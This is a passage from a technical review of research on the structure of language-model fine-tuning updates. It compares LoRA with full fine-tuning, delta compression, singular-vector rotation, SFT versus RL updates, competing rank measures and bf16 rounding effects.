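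The theoretical argument compares the tuned weights with an ideal set W*, which training would reach with unlimited data for the new task. The update then has two main parts:

ΔW = (W_tuned − W*) + (W* − W)

The first part is the error from training on only n examples. For a broad class of estimators that minimise an average loss, this error approaches a normal distribution as n grows, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the second part, Du and colleagues assume that the ideal weights for different tasks lie around the ideal pretrained weights with independent, normally distributed differences. The sum of the two parts is then also normal, with variance

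σ₀²/n + σ²

where σ₀² comes from the training error and σ² from the differences between tasks. Two small remainders are left over, one for each dataset. Du and colleagues treat the remainder from pretraining as negligible because pretraining uses so much data. They expect the one from fine-tuning to make the update deviate slightly from a Gaussian.

They tested the null hypothesis that the distribution of the entries in each layer's query and value matrices lies within 0.001 of a normal distribution in total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The test did not reject this hypothesis in any layer at the 5 percent significance level. They also compared the spectra of the query and value updates in layer 4 with the Marchenko–Pastur noise baseline and found a close match.

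This is weaker evidence for high rank than it may seem. The theoretical argument rules out a low-rank pattern by assumption, because it treats the differences between tasks as independent across entries. The test examines the values of the entries but not their arrangement. Each entry of a LoRA update BA is a sum of r products, so at rank 64 the entries can also look close to Gaussian, although the matrix uses at most 64 of several thousand directions. The comparison with Marchenko–Pastur does bear on rank, but most of the spectrum can match well even if a few directions are much stronger. Altaf found such directions after fine-tuning a smaller model on a cleaned version of the same dataset.

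### What compression removes

Delta compression gives a more practical test. Engineers who serve many fine-tuned versions of one model can store the pretrained weights once and keep a compressed update for each version. If a few directions produce the update's entire effect, discarding the others should not hurt the model's performance.

Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, found that discarding the weaker directions of a fine-tuning update lowered the scores of the models they tested. The singular values of the updates they examined had a long tail, with a few large values followed by many small ones that declined slowly. When they cut the updates of several 7-billion-parameter models to a sixteenth of their size by keeping only the strongest directions, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.2 to 43.2 percent in WizardMath, a mathematics model. A programming model's score on HumanEval,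 a test of writing short programs, fell from 70.7 to 56.7. A Llama 2 chat model lost only 2 to 4 points on its two tests.

They then varied the number of bits for each stored number while keeping the total size fixed. Fewer bits per number leave room for more directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at this size, the number of bits times the number of directions is 2,048, which gives the counts in the middle column:

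| Bits per number | Directions kept | WizardMath on GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 682 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |
| 8 for the top 2, 3 for the next 32, 2 for the rest | 1,002 | 53.6 |

The model scored 11.0 percent before fine-tuning, so the 128 strongest directions recover almost three quarters of the gain, far more than expected if the update were pure noise. But adding several hundred weaker directions raises the score by another eight points, even though every number is then stored less precisely. This mixed scheme comes within two points of the full update's score.

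Scores drop more when the updates of more recent models are truncated. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five models with extensive supervised fine-tuning, including Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation. Keeping only the strongest directions, at an eighth of the update's original size, lowered scores by an average of 35.6 percent, even though this was twice the size used in *Delta-CoMe*. The mathematics model fell from 88.9 to 69.8 percent on GSM8K and from 61.2 to 33.8 percent on the harder MATH benchmark.

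*D-QRELO* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the average change to a weight grew 4.4 times and the average singular value of the update grew 7.0 times. Multiplying an update by a constant would increase both averages by the same factor without changing how its energy is spread across directions. The faster growth of the singular values therefore suggests that the energy also became more evenly spread.

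The method that worked best in *D-QRELO* first keeps only the sign of each entry in the update, with one common scale per matrix. This retains a rough version of the whole update, not just its strongest directions. A low-rank correction then removes part of the remaining error. Compressing to an eighth of the original size this way lowered scores by 6.2 percent on average.

Not every weak direction in a long tail is useful, though, and some can be harmful. *Enhancing Delta Compression in LLMs via SVD-based Quantization Error Minimization* (2025) criticises *Delta-CoMe* for assuming that directions with larger singular values are inherently more important. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) also reports broadly distributed spectra, but in some of its experiments, dropping the weak directions preserved accuracy and reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues.

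Narrow tasks can also produce more concentrated updates. *Delta-SVD* (2025) studied image generators fully fine-tuned to depict a particular subject. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the top 19 percent of directions held 90 percent of the update's energy, and the average stable rank was about 8, compared with a typical full rank of 570.

### Why LoRA must find a different solution

If full updates use hundreds of directions, a LoRA adapter of ordinary rank cannot copy them exactly. The closest rank-r copy of any matrix keeps its r strongest directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of Gaussian noise, the best copy would contain about 1.5 percent of the energy at rank 16 and about 21 percent at rank 256. Real updates are more concentrated, so a copy would do better, but it would still omit many of the directions full fine-tuning changed.

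LoRA does not have to copy the full update, because it trains under the rank limit from the start. Its few directions can adjust to work together without any others, while the strongest directions of a full update were trained alongside all the rest. Biderman and colleagues accept that good low-rank solutions may exist and conclude only that full fine-tuning does not usually find them.

Ping and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They trained rank-128 adapters and full models on the same data, then truncated the full updates to a low rank:

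| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP (short Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 65.4 | 18.6 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Full update, truncated | 54.8 | 5.5 | 26.2 | 42.6 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 58.3 | 11.4 | 17.6 | 31.8 |

In mathematics, LoRA found a better low-rank solution than truncation did. In programming it did worse, but its settings may partly explain this. Ping and colleagues set α to 16, which at rank 128 gives a scaling factor of 1/8, whereas Biderman and colleagues use a factor of 2.

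LoRA can also change different parts of the model than full fine-tuning does. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026) examined an image segmentation model fine-tuned on colon scans and on land-cover images. Much of the energy in the full fine-tuning updates was in a few directions, but on the colon scans, low-rank approximations of the attention updates never performed as well as the originals. The updates from LoRA and another adapter method often had most of their energy in different components from the ones full fine-tuning changed most.

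## The view that direction matters more than rank

Two updates can have the same singular values and still change a model differently. One may act on inputs that the pretrained matrix already passes on strongly, while the other acts on inputs that it barely passes on. Some researchers therefore describe an update by its position relative to the pretrained singular vectors, not by its rank. In their view, fine-tuning mostly preserves the pretrained singular values and changes which input directions map to which output directions.

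### An update in the pretrained frame

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, write each update in the coordinates of the matrix that it changes. Let the pretrained matrix be

W₀ = U₀Σ₀V₀ᵀ

where U₀ holds its N write directions, V₀ its N read directions and Σ₀ its N strengths, with N again the smaller of m and n. For an update ΔW they compute

P = U₀ᵀ ΔW V₀

The entry P_ij = uᵢᵀ ΔW vⱼ is the amount by which the update sends an input along read direction vⱼ to write direction uᵢ. The same calculation on W₀ gives Σ₀, which is zero off the diagonal, because each pretrained read direction feeds only its own write direction. On the tuned matrix it gives Σ₀ + P. The update then splits into three parts:

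- ΔW_diag = U₀ diag(P) V₀ᵀ, which makes existing connections stronger or weaker. For a small update, Pᵢᵢ is approximately the change in the singular value σᵢ.
- ΔW_off = U₀ (P − diag(P)) V₀ᵀ, which connects read directions to write directions that they did not feed before.
- ΔW_rest = ΔW − U₀PV₀ᵀ, which reads from or writes to directions outside the pretrained frame.

The three parts are orthogonal, so their energies add up to the energy of ΔW. Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix has strengths 3 and 1, and P has the rows (0.3, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.1). The strengths rise to about 3.3 and 1.1. The entry 0.2 sends a fifth of any input along the second read direction to the first write direction, where the pretrained matrix sent none of it. The diagonal entries of P account for 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 of the total energy of 0.15, or two thirds.

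Only non-square matrices have a remainder. The gate projection of Llama 3 8B turns 4,096 numbers into 14,336 but has only 4,096 write directions, so it never reaches most of its output space. Qi and colleagues found that the remainder typically holds 26 to 56 percent of an update's energy, and that this share depends mostly on the shapes of the matrices.

A random update would put nearly the same share of its energy, N²/mn, inside the frame. In Llama 3 8B, this share is 100 percent for the query and output projections, 25 percent for the key and value projections, and about 29 percent for the three MLP matrices, which averages 48 percent. The measured averages were 49.9 percent after SFT and 48.8 percent after RL with PPO. A large share outside the frame is therefore no sign that fine-tuning tends toward new directions.

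### Removing the rescaling

Qi and colleagues studied 12 chains of released models, each with a pretrained model and one or more later training stages. The models come from eight families and have 1.5 to 14 billion weights. For 28 of the stages, they added only some parts of the update to the starting weights and tested the result on five mathematics benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

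In 25 stages the full update had raised the average score by at least one point. Without the diagonal part, 24 of these 25 models stayed within 4.3 points of the fully tuned model. The exception lost 20.3 points. It is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a product of heavy distillation: its developers trained a small model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Five of the 25 stages show the range of outcomes:

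| Starting model and training | Before | Full update | Diagonal only | Off-diagonal only | Remainder only | Without diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distillation | 31.3 | 49.2 | 6.4 | 31.3 | 18.5 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT | 21.2 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, SFT | 7.3 | 61.1 | 2.8 | 40.9 | 19.3 | 62.0 |
| MiMo-7B, RL | 9.6 | 49.7 | 10.5 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 47.3 |
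| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RL (PRIME) | 35.8 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 41.2 | 38.6 |

OLMo and MiMo fit the view well, since the diagonal contributes almost nothing to their large gains. In MiMo, the off-diagonal part and the remainder each recover most of the gain alone, although they are at right angles to each other. In Qwen3-8B, each part alone lowers the score, but the off-diagonal part and the remainder together recover nearly all of the gain. The parts interact, so a part's score in isolation does not measure its share of the gain.

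The count of 24 out of 25 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In seven of the 25 stages, the full update added less than 4.3 points, so the starting model would have passed the test. Benchmark noise is also large. In the PRIME run, taking out the diagonal removed 3.5 of the 6.3 points gained, although the diagonal held less than 0.05 percent of the update's energy.

The small size of the diagonal part is a more serious problem. Inside the frame, P has N² entries and only N lie on the diagonal, so a random update would put about 1/N of its in-frame energy there, or 0.024 percent for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. In 14 of the 17 RL stages tested, the diagonal held at most 0.1 percent of the total energy. Removing so little of an update should hardly matter, whatever its direction. These cases do show that training did not mainly rescale pretrained connections, but an update unrelated to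 the pretrained frame would give the same result.

Qi and colleagues recognised this and ran a control. They removed a random component of the same norm as the diagonal, also from inside the pretrained frame, and averaged over three random draws. Only two updates had enough energy on the diagonal for a useful comparison:

| Update | Diagonal's share of energy, % | Points lost without the diagonal | Points lost without a random component |
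|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT | 14.9 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, distillation | 20.4 | 20.3 | 5.0 |

The only fair tests of the claim that rescaling is dispensable gave one result for it and one against. In Qwen3-8B the diagonal mattered much less than its size would suggest, as the view predicts, but in the distilled model it mattered much more. Without it, the distilled model wrote "Wait" an average of 171.7 times per answer instead of 46.4, and often changed course repeatedly without reaching a final answer.

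### Uniform scaling and coordinated rotation

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) studies the same distilled model and suggests what its diagonal contained. He and Cao decompose each matrix separately before and after post-training, then divide each new singular value by the old one at the same position in the spectrum.

The singular value ratios were nearly constant within each matrix and across layers. They were about 0.90 in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, and between 0.995 and 1 in those of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. In models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, most modules had ratios of 0.95 to 1.00, but those of the output projection were 1.36 to 1.41. For comparison, He and Cao divided the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B by those of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining.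 These ratios had a standard deviation of 0.17 in the query projections, compared with 0.005 after instruction tuning.

He and Cao interpret the common factor as a temperature, a setting that controls how evenly a model spreads its attention or its probabilities. If the query and key projections both shrink to 0.9 of their strength, the dot products between queries and keys shrink to roughly 0.81, so attention spreads more evenly over the text.

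In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the output projections grew by 36 percent in every layer, which probably explains most of the model's large diagonal. Based on the ratios of the seven modules, the largest change in a singular value should average 7.8 percent of σ₁. Qi and colleagues measured 7.9 percent, with large differences between matrices. Deleting the diagonal would then undo the growth in the output projections and reduce attention's contribution to the residual stream by about a quarter.

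He and Cao's main intervention keeps the common factor and discards everything else that training did to the singular values. They replaced the tuned values in each matrix with the pretrained ones times a rounded constant, which was 1.4 for the output projections of the distilled models and 1.0 for their other modules:

| Model and test | Tuned singular values, % | Scaled pretrained values, % |
|---|---|---|
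| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 62.9 | 69.5 |
| Distilled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.7 | 41.5 |

The distilled model may have scored higher after the replacement because answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. Its GSM8K answers averaged 427 tokens instead of 540, so it probably reached the limit less often. Together with the result from Qi and colleagues, this suggests that one strength per matrix can matter a great deal, while the changes to individual strengths matter little.

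He and Cao also tried the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and every score fell to zero. They take this as evidence that the shape of the pretrained spectrum is essential. But the Qwen values were about a third smaller on average, and the constant did not correct for that, so the control changed each matrix's overall strength as well as the shape of its spectrum.

Their other finding concerns the singular vectors. Post-training rotated the read and write directions of a matrix by nearly the same orthogonal matrix Q, so that

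W_tuned ≈ (U₀Q)(αΣ₀)(V₀Q)ᵀ

where α is the common scale factor. To test this, He and Cao put the pretrained singular vectors back on the output side of every attention matrix and kept the rotated ones on the input side. The models produced nonsense and scored zero on all four tests. He and Cao then applied the rotation from the input side to the output side. This brought the instruction-tuned model back to 84.5 percent on GSM8K and 66.2 percent on MATH-500, both close to its original scores. The same repair was less reliable in the MLP. In one variant GSM8K accuracy came back only to 61.5 percent, and a distilled 14-billion-parameter model collapsed.

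He and Cao conclude that the rotation encodes the core of what a model learns in post-training. Yet any small update would produce a coordinated rotation. Let θ_U be the angle by which write directions i and j turn towards each other, and θ_V the same angle for the read directions. Standard perturbation theory gives, to first order,

θ_U + θ_V = (P_ij + P_ji)/(σⱼ − σᵢ)

θ_U − θ_V = (P_ij − P_ji)/(σⱼ + σᵢ)

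Neighbouring singular values of a large matrix are very close together, so the sum of the angles can be large while their difference stays small. With σᵢ = 10, σⱼ = 10.1, P_ij = 0.03 and P_ji = 0.01, the sum is 0.4 and the difference is 0.001. Both pairs of directions turn by about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees, although the update is tiny compared with the singular values. A random update would have the same effect.

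Another, simpler explanation for the scores of zero is that joining rotated vectors on one side to unrotated vectors on the other scrambles the pretrained part of the matrix, not only the part that fine-tuning added. The intervention shows that read and write directions have to stay paired. To show that the rotation holds the new skill, He and Cao would have needed to compare it with the rotation from a random update of the same size.

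### Whether reinforcement learning avoids the strongest directions

A team from Meta and the University of Texas at Austin makes a more specific claim in *The Path Not Taken*. It argues that SFT targets the strongest pretrained directions and that RL with automatically checked answers avoids them. The proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. RL trains on the model's own answers and limits how much each step can change their probabilities. The team measures this change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. If a small step changes the distribution by at most K, the norm of the weight change is at most about √(2K/μ). Here μ is a lower bound on how sensitive the distribution is to the weights.
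2. A small change cannot turn or rescale the strong directions by much. If s is the largest singular value of the update, no pretrained singular value changes by more than s. The k strongest directions turn by an angle θ with sin θ ≤ s/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁). The team argues that the update then settles where the loss has low curvature, away from the strongest directions.
3. Rounding to bfloat16 then makes the update look sparse.

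The bounds in this argument hold for any sufficiently small update, whether from RL or SFT. They limit how far the strong directions turn, but do not show that the update avoids those directions. They also cover only one step, while training takes hundreds or thousands.

The team found that RL left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both more. Much of this difference could be due to the overall size of the weight changes. In the training chains that Qi and colleagues studied, RL after an earlier SFT stage changed the weights by 0.03 to 0.7 percent of their norm, compared with 0.6 to 29 percent for SFT.

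To locate the changes more directly, the team rebuilt each pretrained matrix from its k strongest directions and labelled the entries with the largest absolute values "principal weights". RL changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict, and more of the weights with small absolute values than chance would predict. Rounding makes this result more likely, because bfloat16 keeps a change only if it is large enough relative to the weight, and many principal weights are probably large. The team points out that its training software accumulates changes in 32-bit precision, so rounding can't explain the pattern alone, but the comparison still uses weights stored in bfloat16.

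Different runs tend to change the same weights. Five RL runs started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. On average across pairs of runs, 58 percent of the weights that either run changed in one layer's query projection were changed by both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance.

The team attributes this agreement to the structure of the pretrained weights and tested the idea on Qwen3-4B-Base. They rotated the internal coordinates of the attention heads in two layers, and also reordered the heads in one of them, without changing the model's output. After RL, the changed positions in these two layers agreed with those of an unmodified run only at chance level, while agreement in the other layers stayed high. This result does not link the updates to the weaker directions, because reordering moves every head's weights to new positions and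 rotation mixes them, so the overlap would fall regardless of what determined which weights changed.

Freezing weights gives better evidence, because the team chose the trainable weights before RL began. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with several selections and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Share of weights, % | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
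|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal half | 50 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal half | 50 | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small weights | 59 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74 | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74 | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal half of the weights worked better than training the principal half in both measurements, and as well as training a random selection 50% larger. But the advantage over the principal half was only about 1.5 points, and training the principal half alone came within four points of training all the weights. RL appears to work somewhat better on the non-principal weights, but it does not depend on avoiding the principal ones.

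The team also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA whose adapter starts from the strongest singular directions of the pretrained matrix. Across ranks 8, 32 and 64, PiSSA did not clearly outperform ordinary LoRA in RL, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early. The team attributes this to forcing updates into the strong directions. Another possible cause is that PiSSA starts with larger entries in the adapter matrices A and B, so a change of a given size in either matrix alters their product more.

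### Supervised and reinforcement learning updates compared

Qi and colleagues found no clear geometric difference between SFT and RL updates. Except in the two SFT updates with large diagonals, the diagonal held at most 1.1 percent of the energy after SFT, about the same as after RL. The scores differed somewhat more between the two methods. After RL, the off-diagonal part and the remainder usually scored about equally well on their own, while after SFT one of them often scored clearly higher.

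These results don't contradict the claim that RL avoids the strongest directions, because the diagonal of P covers both strong and weak directions. An update could connect the ten strongest read directions to the ten strongest write directions in new ways and have nothing on the diagonal. Testing the claim in this frame would require measuring how much of P's energy lies in the rows and columns of the strongest directions.

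The difference in size is much clearer. When RL followed SFT, the RL step was only 0.004 to 0.17 times as large as the total change from the pretrained model. Its direction was almost unrelated to that of the SFT step. Qi and colleagues measured the cosine between the off-diagonal parts of the two steps. A cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Across 12 pairs of steps, six cosines were significantly negative, three were weakly positive and three were no different from chance.

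Negative cosines between the SFT and RL weight changes suggest that RL partly reverses the preceding SFT. But a statistically significant cosine can still reflect a very small effect, because the cosine between two random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices is typically only about 0.0002. The measured cosines stayed below 0.008. Even if the cosine were −0.008 and the RL change were 0.17 times the size of the SFT change, the largest ratio measured, RL would undo only about 0.14 percent of the SFT change.

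Updates trained separately from the same starting model were more alike, with cosines of 0.003 to 0.146. The training method did not predict the similarity. Pairs of RL updates had cosines between 0.003 and 0.037, while pairs of one SFT update and one RL update had cosines between 0.009 and 0.146.

One SFT and RL pair was far outside this range, with updates that had a cosine of 0.982 and were nearly equal in size. Both are UniReason models with 14 billion weights, and their developers matched the training data and compute. Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm has almost no effect on an update's direction when data and compute are matched. *The Path Not Taken* reports that, in the same two models, RL left 68.3 percent of the weights unchanged and SFT only 18.8 percent.

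The likely cause is a mistaken starting point. Qi and colleagues subtract the weights of Qwen3-14B, which has already been post-trained. *The Path Not Taken* lists Qwen3-14B-Base, the pretrained-only version, as the starting model for both runs. If that is correct, both measured updates include the same large difference between the two Qwen models. If the RL run also changed very little, and the SFT run moved at right angles to this shared difference, the cosine would equal the ratio of the two measured sizes, which are 8.25 and 8.4 percent of the pretrained norm. That ratio is 0.98, almost exactly the reported cosine.

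A web-research agent in the same collection fits this explanation. Qi and colleagues measure its update from Qwen3-8B-Base, but *The Path Not Taken* lists Qwen3-8B as the agent's starting model. The agent's apparent RL update is 8.1 percent of the pretrained norm, while the other RL runs that began directly from a pretrained model changed the weights by only 0.1 to 0.5 percent. The UniReason pair is therefore poor evidence that SFT and RL produce the same update. Its two models also account for two of the 25 improving stages in the test of the diagonal.

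## Why rank measures disagree about the same update

Papers on model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models into one, tend to treat weight updates as using few directions. Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, call the updates of single layers "often low-rank". Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *LoRE-Merging*, observe that a limited number of singular values often dominate. But Mukherjee and colleagues found updates of nearly full rank, and Biderman and colleagues found ranks far above those of ordinary adapters. In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Altaf argues that much of this conflict comes from the choice of measure, because the same singular values can look almost like noise by one measure and very different from noise by another.

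### One update under five measures

Altaf trained two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text:

- instructions: 10,000 examples from the cleaned version of Alpaca, with training on the answers only
- Wikipedia articles
- Python code
- shuffled words: the same Wikipedia articles, with the words of each article in random order.

He trained all the weights except the embeddings. Each run made three passes over about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen or 1.9 million for SmolLM2, with the same optimiser settings. The table gives the averages over all 168 matrices of Qwen for the instruction update, as fractions of full rank:

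| Measure | Instruction update | Noise | Gap below noise, % | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (0.01 σ₁) | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2 | 0.976 |
| Entropy effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12 | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24 | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49 | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78 | 0.178 |

The update's stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise, which means the change is concentrated in relatively few directions. In the 896 by 896 query projections, the stable rank averages about 29, compared with about 226 for noise. The threshold count does not show this concentration, and Altaf at first concluded from it that fine-tuning changes almost every direction about equally. The gap is wider in SmolLM2, where the instruction update has a threshold count of 0.951 but a stable rank of 0.025, 14 times lower than that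 of noise.

Both results are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds on average 4.2 percent of the energy, compared with 0.6 percent in noise. This greatly lowers the stable rank, but the other directions still hold almost 96 percent of the energy. Their strength declines slowly, so nearly all of them exceed a cutoff of one hundredth of σ₁. With a cutoff of one tenth of σ₁, the share of directions counted falls to 0.787, while for noise it stays at 0.964.

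The update's stable rank is still only 0.126 without the strongest direction, compared with 0.440 for noise, so a single outlier does not explain the low value. In Qwen3-0.6B, a released model, the post-training update has an average stable rank of about an eighth of full rank. That many of the strongest directions in each matrix hold 41 percent of the energy, and the other 59 percent is in a long tail made up of the remaining seven eighths.

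So a few directions dominate the top of the spectrum, but fine-tuning also changes many directions in the rest of it. Neither finding shows how many directions the model needs for its new task. The compression tests by Ping and colleagues are better evidence on that. In those tests, discarding the weaker directions lowered the models' scores.

The pretrained weights are a stricter reference than noise, because training has already given them structure. On average, the updates are more concentrated than these weights too. The stable rank of the instruction update is 46 percent below that of the pretrained weights in Qwen and about 80 percent below in SmolLM2. The threshold count again doesn't show the difference in Qwen, where it is almost the same for both. Some modules are exceptions, such as Qwen's down projections, where the update and the pretrained weights have about the same stable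 rank.

### How much the training data matters

A concentrated update after instruction tuning could be a sign that alignment, the training that makes a model a helpful assistant, is a small and targeted change. But other training data produces similar updates. These are the average stable ranks:

| Training data | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
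| Code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Code, as many steps as instructions | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| Shuffled words | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| None (random noise) | 0.436 | 0.354 |

In Qwen, the differences in stable rank between the instruction, Wikipedia and code updates are too small to distinguish from zero. In SmolLM2 the differences are real, since repeating a run with another seed and another sample of data changed its stable rank by at most 0.0003. But the instruction update's stable rank lies between those of the other two.

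Code files are long, so the code runs took only about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,850 for instructions. Altaf therefore repeated the code training for as many steps as the instruction training, using 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens. This moved the code updates further from the instruction updates. So the kind and amount of data affect the shape of an update, but instruction data has no special effect in these two models.

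The data affects the directions more than the shape. Altaf compared the 16 strongest write directions of pairs of updates, using the overlap measure that Hu and colleagues used for adapters. Two SmolLM2 runs on the same kind of data had an overlap of 0.34 to 0.51. For runs on different data (instructions, Wikipedia or code), the overlap was 0.12 to 0.13, still about six times the value for random directions.

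Preference training gave the most surprising match. Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers, starting from the Qwen model he had trained on instructions. In a control run, he swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the DPO model favoured the better answer 65 percent of the time with one seed and 74 percent with another. The control model favoured it 51 percent of the time, which is about chance.

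The two updates were nearly the same. Their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055, and their norms agreed to three digits. The real DPO update had an overlap of 0.27 with the control, almost as high as its overlap of 0.28 with the update from a second run of the same training.

Part of this similarity follows from how DPO works. At the start of training, swapping the two answers in a pair only reverses the sign of that pair's gradient. Each pair therefore pushes the weights along the same line in both runs, and half of the pairs push the same way. The result shows that an update's shape and even its leading directions can be the same whether or not the model has learned the preferences. But it comes from one small model with fairly weak preference learning, and a longer run might produce a clearer difference.

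The shuffled text produced the most concentrated updates, with one direction holding 9 percent of the energy in Qwen and 21 percent in SmolLM2. A model can learn little from such text beyond how often each word occurs, and Qwen's average training loss on it was 5.4, compared with 2.2 on ordinary Wikipedia text.

Altaf tested whether these updates mainly make frequent tokens more probable. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the strongest write direction correlated with token frequency at 0.33 on average for shuffled text, compared with 0.25 for instructions and 0.19 for code, so the effect is not specific to shuffled text. He does not explain the result, and he ran the shuffled-text condition only once per model. The result is still a good reason not to treat concentration as a sign of meaningful learning.

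### Released models and the rounding floor

Altaf also measured thirteen released updates to models with 135 million to 8 billion weights. Seven turn a base model into an instruct model, three are successive post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, and three turn Qwen2.5 models into specialists for code or mathematics. All thirteen have threshold counts between 0.91 and 0.99, and their stable ranks are 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. Depending on the update, a matrix has on average 22 to 243 directions stronger than the strongest direction in a Gaussian matrix with the same shape and energy.

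Some of the weak directions in these updates come from rounding to bfloat16 (bf16), in which the values near a weight w are |w|/256 to |w|/128 apart. If the training software keeps its only copy of the weights in this format, any step smaller than half this gap disappears, as *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains. In Altaf's first experiments, between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed for this reason, and he discarded the runs because his measurements largely reflected rounding.

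The usual remedy is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps add up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* gives an example with a learning rate of 0.000003. A typical step is about that size, but a weight of 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.00004 before its bf16 version changes, which takes more than ten steps in the same direction.

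In reinforcement learning (RL), a bf16 copy of the model generates the answers. Few of its weights change at each step, so it can fall well behind the 32-bit master copy. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports a lag of 50 to 150 steps in Qwen3-1.7B. The saved 32-bit model could score 12 to 50 points lower than its bf16 copy. An RL run can therefore end with two different updates, and researchers reporting the update's rank have to specify which copy they measured.

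For released models, Altaf estimated how much rounding could contribute. He simulated an independent error of up to half a gap in every weight of both checkpoints and calculated the largest singular value of the resulting matrix. Rounding alone cannot create a direction stronger than this value, which he calls the rounding floor. The simulation exaggerates the problem for weights that barely moved, because both checkpoints then store the same number and the error cancels. He therefore also counted the entries of ΔW that are exactly zero. Seven of the thirteen updates show the range:

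| Update | Size, % of the weights' norm | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise | Directions above the floor, % | Entries exactly zero, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, instruct | 7.8 | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 | 97 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 1.2 | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 | 78 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruct | 8.4 | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 | 97 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156 | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 | 100 | 0.1 |
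| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 9.8 | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 | not measured | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4 | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 | 13 | 38.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL | 0.3 | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 | 3 | 51.6 |

Rounding is a minor concern for most pairs, but not for the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2. By threshold count, both stages appear to use more than 90 percent of all directions, but only 13 percent of directions in the DPO stage and 3 percent in the RL stage are stronger than rounding could produce. Their very low stable ranks reflect a few real directions on top of rounding error, and Altaf draws no conclusion from these ranks about preference training or RL.

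The same caution applies to the nearly full ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported for other models after DPO and RL. Their measure also counts directions, with an unstated tolerance, and many weights in those models had not changed either. Rounding may account for part of the count, but how much is unknown. In *The Path Not Taken*, the apparent sparsity of RL updates largely disappeared at a higher learning rate, which suggests that many changes had been too small to register in bf16.

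A rank measure also doesn't show when the starting checkpoint is wrong, as it seems to have been for the UniReason models. The main released version of the OLMo 2 1B base model is not the parent of the released SFT model, and the cosine between their weights is 0.00. Yet their difference has a stable rank of 0.077, almost the same as the 0.080 of the true SFT update. Altaf found the real parent in a separate branch of the release, and the cosine between its weights and the SFT model's is 0.995.

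### Whether an unchanged rank shows that post-training is superficial

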